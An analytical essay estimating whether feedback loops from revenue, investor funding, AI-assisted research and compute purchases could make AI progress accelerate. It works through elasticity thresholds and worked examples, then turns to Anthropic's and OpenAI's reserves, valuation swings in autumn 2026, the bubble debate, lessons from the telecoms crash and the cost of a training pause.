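Nobody knows how much a better model helps a lab raise money, but economists have worked out how strong the whole loop must be for progress to speed itself up. Several parts of that calculation have rough estimates, so we can see how much depends on the fundraising effect.

### The revenue loop without investors

A lab trains a better model, sells more, spends the extra money on compute and uses the compute to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. In their model, output can be a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue, and they think the single-firm loop is already operating.

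The strength of this revenue loop is the product of two elasticities:

strength = ε(Y,C) × ε(C,T)

Here Y is revenue, C is capability, T is training compute, and ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of Y with respect to C. If 1% more compute improves a model enough to raise revenue by 0.7%, the strength is 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute accumulates one-for-one with output. If revenue is 1% higher, the lab adds 1% more compute that year than it otherwise would have. The growth rate of compute is then k × T^(strength − 1), where k is a constant that depends on the price of chips and the share of revenue spent on them. At a strength of exactly 1, compute grows at a steady rate. Above 1, the growth rate rises as compute accumulates, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, growth slows:

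| Strength of the loop | Growth rate once compute is ten times as large |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% of the original rate |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 158% |

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its budget determines how much compute it has in a year, not how much it adds to a stock. The threshold for the loop's strength is still 1. If a renting lab's compute tripled last year, it will triple again this year at a strength of 1. At a strength of 0.7, it will grow about 2.2x this year and 1.7x the next.

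A loop below the threshold can still amplify an outside change. If chip prices halve permanently, the lab can rent twice as much compute for the same money. The extra compute produces better models, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, and so on. The lab eventually has ten times as much compute at a loop strength of 0.7, and four times as much at 0.5.

### The full condition for acceleration

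Revenue also pays for data and for the compute that researchers use, and better models help with the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one condition. Algorithmic progress accelerates without outside help if this sum is greater than 1:

- **research loop:** ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]
- **plus training loop:** ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
- **plus research-compute loop:** ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]

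A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab needs less training compute to reach the same capability. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves.

| Elasticity | What responds | To a 1% rise in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε(Y,C) | Revenue or GDP | Capability | Rough estimate for revenue, little for GDP |
| ε(C,T) | Capability | Training compute | About 6.5 |
| ε(C,D) | Capability | Data | No estimate |
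| ε(C,A) | Capability | Algorithmic efficiency | Assumed equal to ε(C,T) |
| ε(Ȧ,C) | Rate of algorithmic improvement | Capability | Very little |
| ε(Ȧ,A) | Rate of algorithmic improvement | Algorithmic efficiency already reached | Below 1 in historical studies |
| ε(Ȧ,E) | Rate of algorithmic improvement | Compute for experiments | Inconclusive |
| ε(Ȧ,K) | Rate of algorithmic improvement | Compute for running AI researchers | No direct estimate |

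The one-for-one assumption covers data and research compute as well as training compute. If better models brought in no more revenue, ε(Y,C) would be 0 and only the research loop would remain. If the training loop were stronger than 1, progress would accelerate even if AI never contributed to research, because sales would pay for ever more compute.

The condition builds on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models a whole economy where better technology in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors made the model's output grow without limit within six years.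 Because the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, it is not a forecast of what labs can do with their present revenue.

### Adding investors to the budget

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that Y could instead stand for a lab's budget, the money it has for compute, data and researchers, whether from sales or fundraising. They do not split the budget between the two, but the split is simple. If revenue R makes up a share s of the budget B and outside finance F makes up the rest, then

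ε(B,C) = s × ε(R,C) + (1 − s) × ε(F,C)

Going by revenue coverage in the third quarter of 2026, s is close to 1 for Anthropic and about a half for OpenAI.

Suppose all the outside finance comes from selling shares. The cash raised each year is the share of the company sold, times the revenue multiple, times revenue. Elasticities of multiplied quantities add up, so ε(F,C) is ε(R,C) plus the elasticities of the multiple and the share sold. Substituting this gives

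ε(B,C) = ε(R,C) + (1 − s) × [ε(multiple,C) + ε(share sold,C)]

If the lab sells the same share every year at the same multiple, the bracket is 0. Better models then raise the budget by the same percentage as revenue, however much of the budget investors supply.

Investors in that case enlarge the budget and bring it forward, but they do not make the loop stronger. A lab that sells 7.5% of itself each year at 20 times revenue raises $1.50 for every dollar of revenue, so it can spend 2.5 times its revenue. If revenue triples every year, customers alone could pay for the same budget ten months later. Similarly, in the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more spending speeds up research progress but does not change whether small gains grow or fade from one generation of models to the next.

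Expectations strengthen the loop only if better models raise the multiple or persuade owners to sell a larger share of the lab. Neither can continue indefinitely, because owners can sell at most the whole lab, and a multiple can keep rising only if investors expect ever faster growth from an ever larger company. Expectations could lift the loop above the threshold for a few years, but eventually revenue alone would have to keep it there.

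So far the bracket has probably been negative, since Anthropic's multiple fell by 70% between March 2025 and November 2026. Spending has also grown more slowly than revenue. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold and its operating costs rose fivefold, so costs rose about 0.6% for each 1% rise in revenue. OpenAI's costs rose about 0.8% for each 1% rise in revenue in 2025. Anthropic still holds most of the money it has raised, which it is keeping to pay for future compute, so its spending may catch up.

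Debt fits the same formula if lenders advance a fixed amount per dollar of revenue, but the lab must then repay it from later budgets.

### A worked example

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of where the labs stand. It needs a number for how much revenue rises with capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in August 2026 that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

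To express that as an elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. An elasticity with respect to capability is then the change in the natural logarithm of a quantity for each ECI point. For revenue this is ln 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.15. Their figure of 6.5 for ε(C,T) means that multiplying training compute by ten adds 15 points to the index. Multiplying the two gives

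0.154 × 6.5 = 1.00

So ten times the compute produces a model 15 points better, which earns ten times the revenue, which pays for ten times the compute. With these numbers, the revenue loop is at the threshold. A different scale for capability would change both elasticities but not their product.

The figure is nearly the same for the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not depend on Anthropic taking customers from OpenAI. Their combined run rate grew about 15-fold, from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to roughly $99 billion at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the start of that period, scored 142.7 according to Epoch AI, and the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August. That is tenfold growth in sales for every 15.5 points.

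#### How much of the growth is adoption?

ε(Y,C) should exclude growth that comes from wider adoption of existing models, because better models did not cause it. Past data can't separate the effect of adoption from the effect of better models. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, so a chart of revenue against capability looks the same as one of revenue against time.

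The table shows how much weaker the loop becomes if adoption accounts for part of the tenfold growth. Fifteen points take about 13 months at the recent pace.

| Growth from adoption alone over 15 points | Growth left for better models | ε(Y,C) | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10x | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| 1.5x | 6.7x | 0.126 | 0.82 |
| 2x | 5x | 0.107 | 0.70 |
| 3x | 3.3x | 0.080 | 0.52 |
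| 5x | 2x | 0.046 | 0.30 |

The AI Futures Project points out that revenue also depends on a lab's profit margins and on how much compute it uses to serve customers. A lab can sell more without a better model by moving chips from research to serving customers. The group uses 5x to 7x a year as the current rate of revenue growth and expects it to slow. With an index rising 15 points a year, that rate implies a strength of 0.70 to 0.84 even if none of the growth comes from adoption.

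The 6.5 is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues took it from the slope of a line fitted to many models' scores and training compute. Newer models usually use better algorithms as well as more compute, which can make the slope too steep. The training compute of leading models has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3x to 10x a year. If both raise the index equally, an index rising 14 points a year implies about 5.4 with the low estimate of algorithmic progress and 3.7 with the high one. The loop's strength would then be 0.83 or 0.56, respectively, before subtracting any adoption.

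A strength well below 1 therefore looks more likely than one above 1. Adoption must account for some of the growth, since few large businesses changed all their software within months of a model's release.

#### Varying the revenue share and the multiple

Investors' reactions matter more for a lab that depends more on their funding. The next table starts from the case in which adoption doubles revenue, so the revenue loop has a strength of 0.70. The lab sells a constant share of itself, and the table varies how much the revenue multiple responds to each extra ECI point.

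| Change in the multiple per ECI point | Revenue pays for 100% of the budget | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| No change | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rises 2% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Rises 5% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Anthropic's multiple fell by about 5% per point as the frontier advanced from March 2025 to November 2026. Better models may not have caused the fall, since multiples also fall when expected growth arrives. For this loop to reach 1 at a lab like OpenAI, which gets half its budget from revenue, the multiple would have to rise by about 9% per point, or roughly fourfold a year. The labs' funding rounds show no rise like that. If better models do make capital cheaper, the effect probably strengthens the loop a little but doesn't determine whether it accelerates.

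This also weakens the loop at OpenAI, the lab that most needs outside money. If the multiple keeps falling, OpenAI's budget grows more slowly than its revenue, while Anthropic's budget would be affected only slightly.

### Adding the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the research loop but not of the economic loops. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. If ε(C,A) is 6.5, the research loop reaches the threshold when each ECI point raises research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

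Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. But the gain from each point has probably been growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current one. In a later note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

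They left out the economic loops partly for simplicity and partly because those loops are slower. Their slowness is a good reason to ignore them in a forecast for the next few months, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a threshold test. The loops' strengths add up, so a research loop too weak to pass the test on its own could pass with help from revenue.

If labs spend their research money efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute equals compute's share of research spending. If that share is two-thirds, the research-compute loop is roughly two-thirds as strong as the training loop. This calculation leaves out data because nobody has an estimate for it.

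| Assumptions | Research loop | Training loop | Research-compute loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers 4x as productive; no growth from adoption; spending rises in line with revenue | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| Same, but adoption doubles revenue over 15 points | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Researchers 2x as productive; adoption triples revenue; spending rises 0.6% for each 1% of revenue | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.8 |

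The 2x in the last row is one AI Futures forecaster's median estimate of how much AI speeds up coding. The totals range from below the threshold to more than twice as high, and the inputs are too weak to show which total is right. Still, the two economic loops together contribute about two to three times as much as the research loop in every row. A research loop below 1 is therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress as a whole can accelerate.

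The higher totals are hard to reconcile with the index, which has risen in a straight line. If the loops had been far above 1 since 2024, it should have started to curve upwards. Investors' money and the number of researchers also grew quickly over those years, which would have pushed the index up even with weak loops. Either the combined strength is nearer the bottom of the table, or long delays and shortages have hidden the acceleration.

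The research-compute loop may also be less than two-thirds as strong as the training loop. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human researchers kept finding more improvements. If this pattern holds more broadly, spending more on AI agents that do research would produce little progress.

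Compute could also limit the research loop, which would make the economic loops more important. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has mainly helped large training runs. In an extreme example from the paper's appendix, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the level of the algorithms. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which capability cannot improve until the lab buys more compute. Gains from a burst of AI-driven research would stop there unless the lab could pay for larger training runs with revenue or investors' money.

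In *RSI Simulator*, a web game from the investment firm Paradigm, players run an AI lab and invest labour, compute and data in research until progress sustains itself. Paradigm chose the game's elasticities for teaching, not prediction, and offers a separate explorer for studying how the models depend on them.

### Delays between rounds

Each round of the loop takes time because the lab has to release a model, sell it, order chips, wait for them and train the next model. Burtsev's analysis, which concerns research, shows that this delay doesn't change the threshold but limits how quickly acceleration becomes visible. The same reasoning applies to money. If the loop's strength is 1.2, the logarithmic growth rate is multiplied by 1.2 each round and doubles in about 3.8 rounds.

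Investors can shorten each round of the loop by paying for chips before sales revenue can. Suppose it takes a year of sales to pay for the next order of chips and 15 months for them to arrive. A round then lasts 27 months, and the growth rate takes about 8.6 years to double. If investors pay for the order when the model is released, a round lasts 15 months and the growth rate doubles in 4.8 years. This is another way expectations can speed up progress without strengthening the loop.

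If the loop's strength is below 1, shorter rounds bring the gains sooner, but the loop also runs out sooner. A lab that raised money early may seem to be accelerating for two or three years when it is only getting the gains of a fading loop earlier.

Near the threshold, delays make a strong loop hard to recognise. Burtsev points out that progress in a system just above the threshold can look ordinary at first, while large budgets can produce fast progress in a system well below it. A jump in the index or in revenue therefore does not establish that the loop has crossed 1.

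### Chips, power and rising prices

The one-for-one assumption is reasonable for a small lab, which can double its orders without changing the price of chips. It fails when all labs buy more at once and suppliers cannot keep up. Let η be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price of compute rises by 1%. A 1% larger budget then buys η ÷ (1 + η) per cent more compute, and the rest of the increase goes to higher prices.

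| Elasticity of supply (η) | Extra compute from a 1% larger budget | A loop of 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.35 |
| 0 | None | 0 |

The last row describes a hard limit, such as a region with no spare electricity. Extra investor money then goes to whoever owns the existing chips and power connections instead of creating more compute. Anthropic's expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was a mild example. Local opposition can also restrict supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

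Suppliers can build more factories and power stations over several years, so η is larger in the long run. If engineers improve chips at a steady rate, a dollar buys more compute each year, which raises growth without strengthening the loop. The loop gets stronger only if AI itself improves the chips or helps to make them. Forethought, a research group, estimated that once AI can do this work, the chance that the resulting feedback could sustain acceleration on its own is about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, compared with about 50% for software. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the physical loops would take longer because people have to build factories.

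The size of the economy also limits revenue growth. Labs can raise revenue quickly while they are a small part of the economy, but customers cannot spend more than they earn. Cunningham and colleagues list "running out of GDP" among the reasons an acceleration might stop. If AI made the whole economy grow faster, the limit would rise, but ε(Y,C) would then have to measure the effect on GDP, and there is little evidence about that effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% on average over the next three years.

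The loop's strength can also differ between one lab and the industry because labs affect each other. Burtsev extends the research model to several labs that learn from each other. If two identical labs each have a loop strength of 0.7, and an improvement at one adds 0.4 to the other's, their combined strength is 1.1, so they can accelerate together even though neither could alone. Competition may have the opposite effect on money, since Kimi K3's release in July 2026 seems to have hurt the shares of its closest rivals. If each lab's gain took 0.2 from the other's loop, two labs improving at the same pace would each have a strength of only 0.5. An estimate from one successful lab would then be too high for the industry.

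### When expectations partly come true

Investors forecast a lab's revenue and also help produce it with the money they provide. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of revenue, and investors will supply $1 for every dollar of revenue they expect next year. If the lab spent only its own $10 billion, next year's revenue would stay the same. Each 1% added to its budget raises next year's revenue by 0.7%.

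| Revenue investors expect | Money they supply | Lab's budget | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $16.2 billion |
| $23 billion | $23 billion | $33 billion | $23.1 billion |
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | $30.9 billion |

Revenue would exceed the pessimists' expectations and fall short of the optimists', but the optimists' lab would earn almost twice as much. Raising expected revenue by $30 billion brings in $30 billion more funding and about $15 billion more revenue. Revenue would match expectations only if they were about $23 billion.

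Revenue rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar investors expect, so forecast errors shrink. Investors who expected $40 billion would lower their forecast after seeing $31 billion, and under the same rule the forecast would gradually settle near $23 billion. If revenue responded more strongly, more than one forecast could be self-fulfilling, and the same lab might prosper or stagnate depending on what investors believed at the start.

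Fast revenue growth is therefore weak evidence that investors judged a lab correctly, because some of it comes from their own money. The test is whether the extra sales eventually repay that money. In the example, the optimists paid $30 billion for an extra $15 billion of revenue a year, before the cost of serving customers. That could be a good investment if the sales last for many years, but a poor one if the model loses its customers after six months.

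### Models in which investors look ahead

Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment follows output, so expecting high sales in five years does not lead anyone in their model to invest more today. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, comes closer to the expectations loop because investment depends on future returns. A larger stock of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

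In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and other equipment and buildings. The planner chooses the split that gives people the greatest total benefit from consumption over all future years, counting later benefits for less. If the planner expects AI to automate much more work in ten years, it is worth consuming less now to build chips. Investment therefore rises before the revenue that justifies it, as it has at the labs.

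*GATE* also includes some of the limits described above. Adding chips quickly costs more than adding them slowly, and energy supply limits total compute. In one optional setting, investors are unsure how much compute AI needs to automate a given share of work, and they update their beliefs as results come in. The researchers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment. In another setting, the planner ignores some of the benefits of research, to reflect that a company usually can't collect all the value of what it discovers.

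The planner controls the whole economy, so the model has no separate labs, share sales, loans or valuations. Epoch AI chose this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. A lab can spend more than it earns because outside investors supply the difference, but the world as a whole has no outside investors. Each extra dollar for chips has to come from consumption or another investment. As AI spending becomes a larger part of the economy, labs' financing will become more like the planner's tradeoff, and investors will probably want higher returns before they give up more.

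*GATE* cannot answer the question that Cunningham and colleagues left open, because no one has to persuade its planner to invest. In the basic version, the planner also knows the future, so its expectations are always correct. A model of the expectations loop would need investors who can be wrong, labs that compete for their money, and contracts that labs must pay even after investors change their minds.

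## What happens when investors lose confidence or a lab slows down

The expectations loop can also run backwards. When investors expect less growth, they put a lower value on a lab, and the lab has to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises. It raises less, buys less compute and improves its models more slowly, which gives investors a reason to lower their forecasts again. Meanwhile, the lab still owes the full price of the compute it has already ordered.

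### A lab whose valuation halves

Take a hypothetical lab with $40 billion of yearly revenue and $70 billion of spending. It owes $35 billion for contracted compute and $20 billion for staff and other costs, and it chooses to spend another $15 billion on compute that it has not committed to. Investors supply the missing $30 billion by buying new shares at a valuation of $600 billion before the sale. Then the valuation halves, and the owners can either sell the same share of the lab as before or raise the same amount of cash. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

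| | Before the fall | Same share sold | Same cash raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation before the sale | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Cash raised | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of the lab sold | 4.8% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Total budget | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Contracted compute | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Staff and other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra compute | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If the owners refuse to sell more than 4.8% of the company, the budget falls by 21% but compute spending falls by 30%, because the lab can cut only the compute it has not yet ordered. At a loop strength of 0.70, next year's revenue is then about 22% lower than it would have been, so a lab that was going to double its sales to $80 billion reaches $62 billion. If its compute contracts rise to $50 billion that year and its other costs stay at $20 billion, it has to find another $8 billion before it can buy any extra compute, instead of having $10 billion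 left over.

Long-term chip contracts also limit how much a lab's progress slows in a downturn. The lab has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so it will keep training models on them. A lab with only short contracts would lose more compute but would be less likely to run out of money.

If investors permanently lost confidence and halved OpenAI's revenue multiple, its budget would immediately fall by a quarter, because about half of it comes from investors. Lower sales would then shrink the budget further in each round of the loop. At a loop strength of 0.70, OpenAI would end up with about 60% less compute than it otherwise would have.

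Some of Anthropic's obligations get more expensive if its sales disappoint. Anthropic can pay Broadcom in convertible notes, and if it had issued all the notes it can, missing its revenue targets would add $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares, and would receive twice as many if the share price halved. Similarly, a lab that pays staff in shares has to issue twice as many to give them the same pay if its share price halves.

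### How long the reserves last

A lab can postpone all of this by spending its savings. With $45 billion in the bank, the hypothetical lab could cover its missing $15 billion a year for three years. Anthropic held about $131 billion before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, or $146.6 billion at the end of September counting short-term investments and unused bank credit. The listing brought in another $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), and the private placement $26 billion. Added to the $146.6 billion, these bring the total to about $264 billion.

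OpenAI said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, Hindustan Times reported, and it has since raised $15 billion. A balance sheet can include assets other than cash, so $145 billion is a generous estimate of what it can spend. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, more than the roughly $600 billion in compute spending it described to investors in February.

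The table estimates how long each lab's money would last if it raised no more. The estimates for Anthropic use its published payment schedule. OpenAI has not published one, so the estimates for OpenAI assume that its bills rise in the same pattern as Anthropic's until the end of 2030.

| What happens | Anthropic (about $264 billion) | OpenAI (about $145 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter results continue | No practical limit | About 3.3 years |
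| Sales stay flat while contracts come due | About the end of 2030 | About 18 months |
| Sales halve at once while contracts come due | About 3 years | About 16 months |

OpenAI's last two figures count only compute costs, not staff, marketing or anything else, so they overstate how long its reserves would last if it has to pay its contracts in full. They understate it if OpenAI can cancel or renegotiate some of those contracts, which seems likely, since a supplier that has built data centres for one customer may prefer a smaller payment to none. If OpenAI's loss keeps rising by 8% a quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, its reserves would last about 2.2 years instead of 3.3.

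Anthropic could go several years without new investors even if its sales fell by half, but OpenAI has to keep growing or keep raising money.

### Anthropic's value in autumn 2026

Investors changed their estimates of Anthropic's value by hundreds of billions of dollars several times in autumn 2026. The values after the listing are based on 18.1 billion shares, including those Anthropic has granted to staff or set aside for them.

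| Date | Value | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | – |
| Late October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | – |
| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion (some said $1.1 trillion) | – |
| 18 November, offer price | $1.5 trillion | $83 |
| 19 November, first close | $1.8 trillion | $97.17 |
| 25 November | $1.3 trillion | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $1.9 trillion | $106.45 |
| 3 December | $2.2 trillion | About $120 |

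The October fall followed a briefing at which Anthropic told investors that its quarterly growth had slowed to about a third of the second-quarter rate, according to The Paypers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* lists falling prices as another reason for the lower estimates. Anthropic had cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI reduced its prices fivefold in July.

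Anthropic's results probably did not cause the whole drop. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by only about 4% on the third-quarter figures, because traders already knew that its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. Prospective buyers of the shares cut their valuations by more than a quarter. During the same weeks, technology shares fell around the world as investors doubted that data centres would pay for themselves quickly. Bond yields also rose, which reduced the value of the distant profits that make up most of Anthropic's price.

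The November fall had more to do with the stock market than with Anthropic. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, and buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value by about 14%, just over twice as much. Shares in young companies whose profits are expected far in the future often move more than the market.

Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share then valued the company at $1.5 trillion including staff shares, or $1.1 trillion without them. Buyers had been discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. They had probably counted staff shares too, since the original range of $70 to $78 a share corresponds to a similar $1.3 to $1.4 trillion with them. On that basis, the offer price was above the buyers' estimates, and strong orders had restored most of the value lost in the November fall.

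Anthropic's shares were volatile over the next two weeks. On the day of the listing, the S&P 500 fell for a sixth session in a row, according to Hindustan Times, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* reported that Anthropic's shares kept falling the following Monday, even though Nvidia had reinstated Huang and other AI shares had recovered. Filings published that day showed that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold about $280 million of shares at the offer price. The prospectus had announced sales by the founders, so these sales should not have surprised investors much.

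Anthropic's shares were at $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributed much of the slump to sentiment. By 1 December the shares had regained their opening price of $111.50, and two days later they were 45% above the offer price.

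These price changes did not affect the money Anthropic had already raised. If it had sold the same shares at the 25 November price, it would have received about $13 billion less. At the 3 December price, it would have received about $53 billion more. The difference of about $66 billion over eight days is nearly four times Anthropic's quarterly revenue. A lab with large reserves can wait for a better price, but one that is about to run out of cash has to accept whatever investors offer.

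OpenAI has had to raise money during the same period. CNA cited a report that it was struggling to raise $20 billion, and some of its investors told The Wall Street Journal that they had become more concerned about its finances.

### Is AI investment a bubble?

People usually call a market a bubble when buyers pay more than any reasonable forecast of profits would justify, often because they expect to resell at a higher price. In AI, people disagree about whether the labs' shares are overpriced and whether companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for. Either could be true without the other, since an investor could overpay for shares in a lab whose data centres are full.

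New Constructs, an investment research firm, called Anthropic's listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility", Yeni Şafak reported. The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. That comparison overstates the burden because sales have grown so fast. At October's run rate, the same commitments equal about five years of revenue. But the commitments have grown too, and Anthropic's own total, which includes all leases and purchases, is now more than twice as large.

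The critics' other main argument is that prices are falling. According to Morningstar, the price of processing text fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, presumably per million tokens. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI, so customers willing to wait can get similar performance for less money. Vercel, which hosts software for developers, said that open models processed 13% of the text on its platform in April and more than half in August.

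Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, replied that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. Customers would have to use ten times as much to offset a cut that deep, so his argument holds only if usage keeps growing extremely fast. Vercel's figures give it some support. Open models handled most of the text on its platform, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to send a large volume of simple work to cheap models and pay much more for the work that needs the best one.

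The investment bank Oppenheimer, which has the most specific forecast among the optimists, expects Anthropic to earn $275.1 billion of revenue in 2028 with an operating margin above 20%, and thinks the shares should be worth $150. Canaccord, another investment bank, set a target of $135 and argued that AI will compete for companies' wage budgets as well as their software budgets. Brokers rarely start covering a newly listed company with a negative opinion, so their shared optimism is less informative than their forecasts.

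Oppenheimer's revenue forecast requires Anthropic's sales to grow about 2.3x a year from 2026, the same as its latest three-month pace. The margin looks harder to reach. Anthropic's non-compute costs were about 34% of revenue in the third quarter, excluding a one-off charge. At that share, it would have about $181 billion left for compute and profit in 2028, and its compute contracts for that period average $117 billion a year. That leaves a margin of about 23%, but only if Anthropic buys almost no compute beyond what it has already ordered, and it has always bought more as it grew. A lab that limited its compute to reach the target would also risk falling behind its rivals.

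Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a possible "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, in which share prices would fall, borrowers would find their debts harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive revenue that labs had promised them.

Demand for AI looks real, because Anthropic's customers already pay for nearly all its current operations. But that does not settle whether today's share prices are justified. A company with rapidly growing sales can still fail if it has committed to spending based on even faster growth.

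### What the telecoms crash left behind

During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, for example, American companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow almost without limit. WorldCom claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling every year. Demand was growing very fast, but the companies had borrowed and built for growth several times faster.

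The Nasdaq composite index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The network kept working under its new owners, whose costs were far lower because they had not paid for its construction. Cheap capacity then helped new services such as online video spread.

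Some companies survived the dot-com crash because they had raised money before it. Amazon sold €690 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, a few weeks before the market peaked. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value, but its sales almost doubled between 1999 and 2001, and it made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. Its share price was a poor guide to its future in both the boom and the crash. Anthropic's listing gave it a much larger cash reserve for a downturn than Amazon's bond sale did.

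A crash in AI would leave behind less durable equipment than the telecom crash did, because fibre can carry traffic for decades while AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear. Buildings and power connections last longer, and trained models do not wear out. Customers could keep running existing models on cheap second-hand chips even if the labs that trained them went bankrupt. The main loss would be new models, because investors would probably not pay for ever larger training runs soon after losing money on the previous ones. Progress could therefore slow even while the use of existing AI kept growing.

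### What a pause costs

A lab can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows users' intentions and human values. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

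A lab still owes payments on its compute contracts during a delay. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, or about $8.2 billion every six weeks. Under the contract terms reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), six weeks of compute will cost about $4.3 billion from SpaceX, once SpaceX delivers its full capacity, and an average of at least $1.3 billion from Amazon.

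Most of that compute will stay in use, since Anthropic can serve customers or run other research with it. Research took about two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If final training runs take about 10% of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the postponed run accounts for only about $0.5 billion of the $8.2 billion. Anthropic could use that share for other work too while it is short of capacity.

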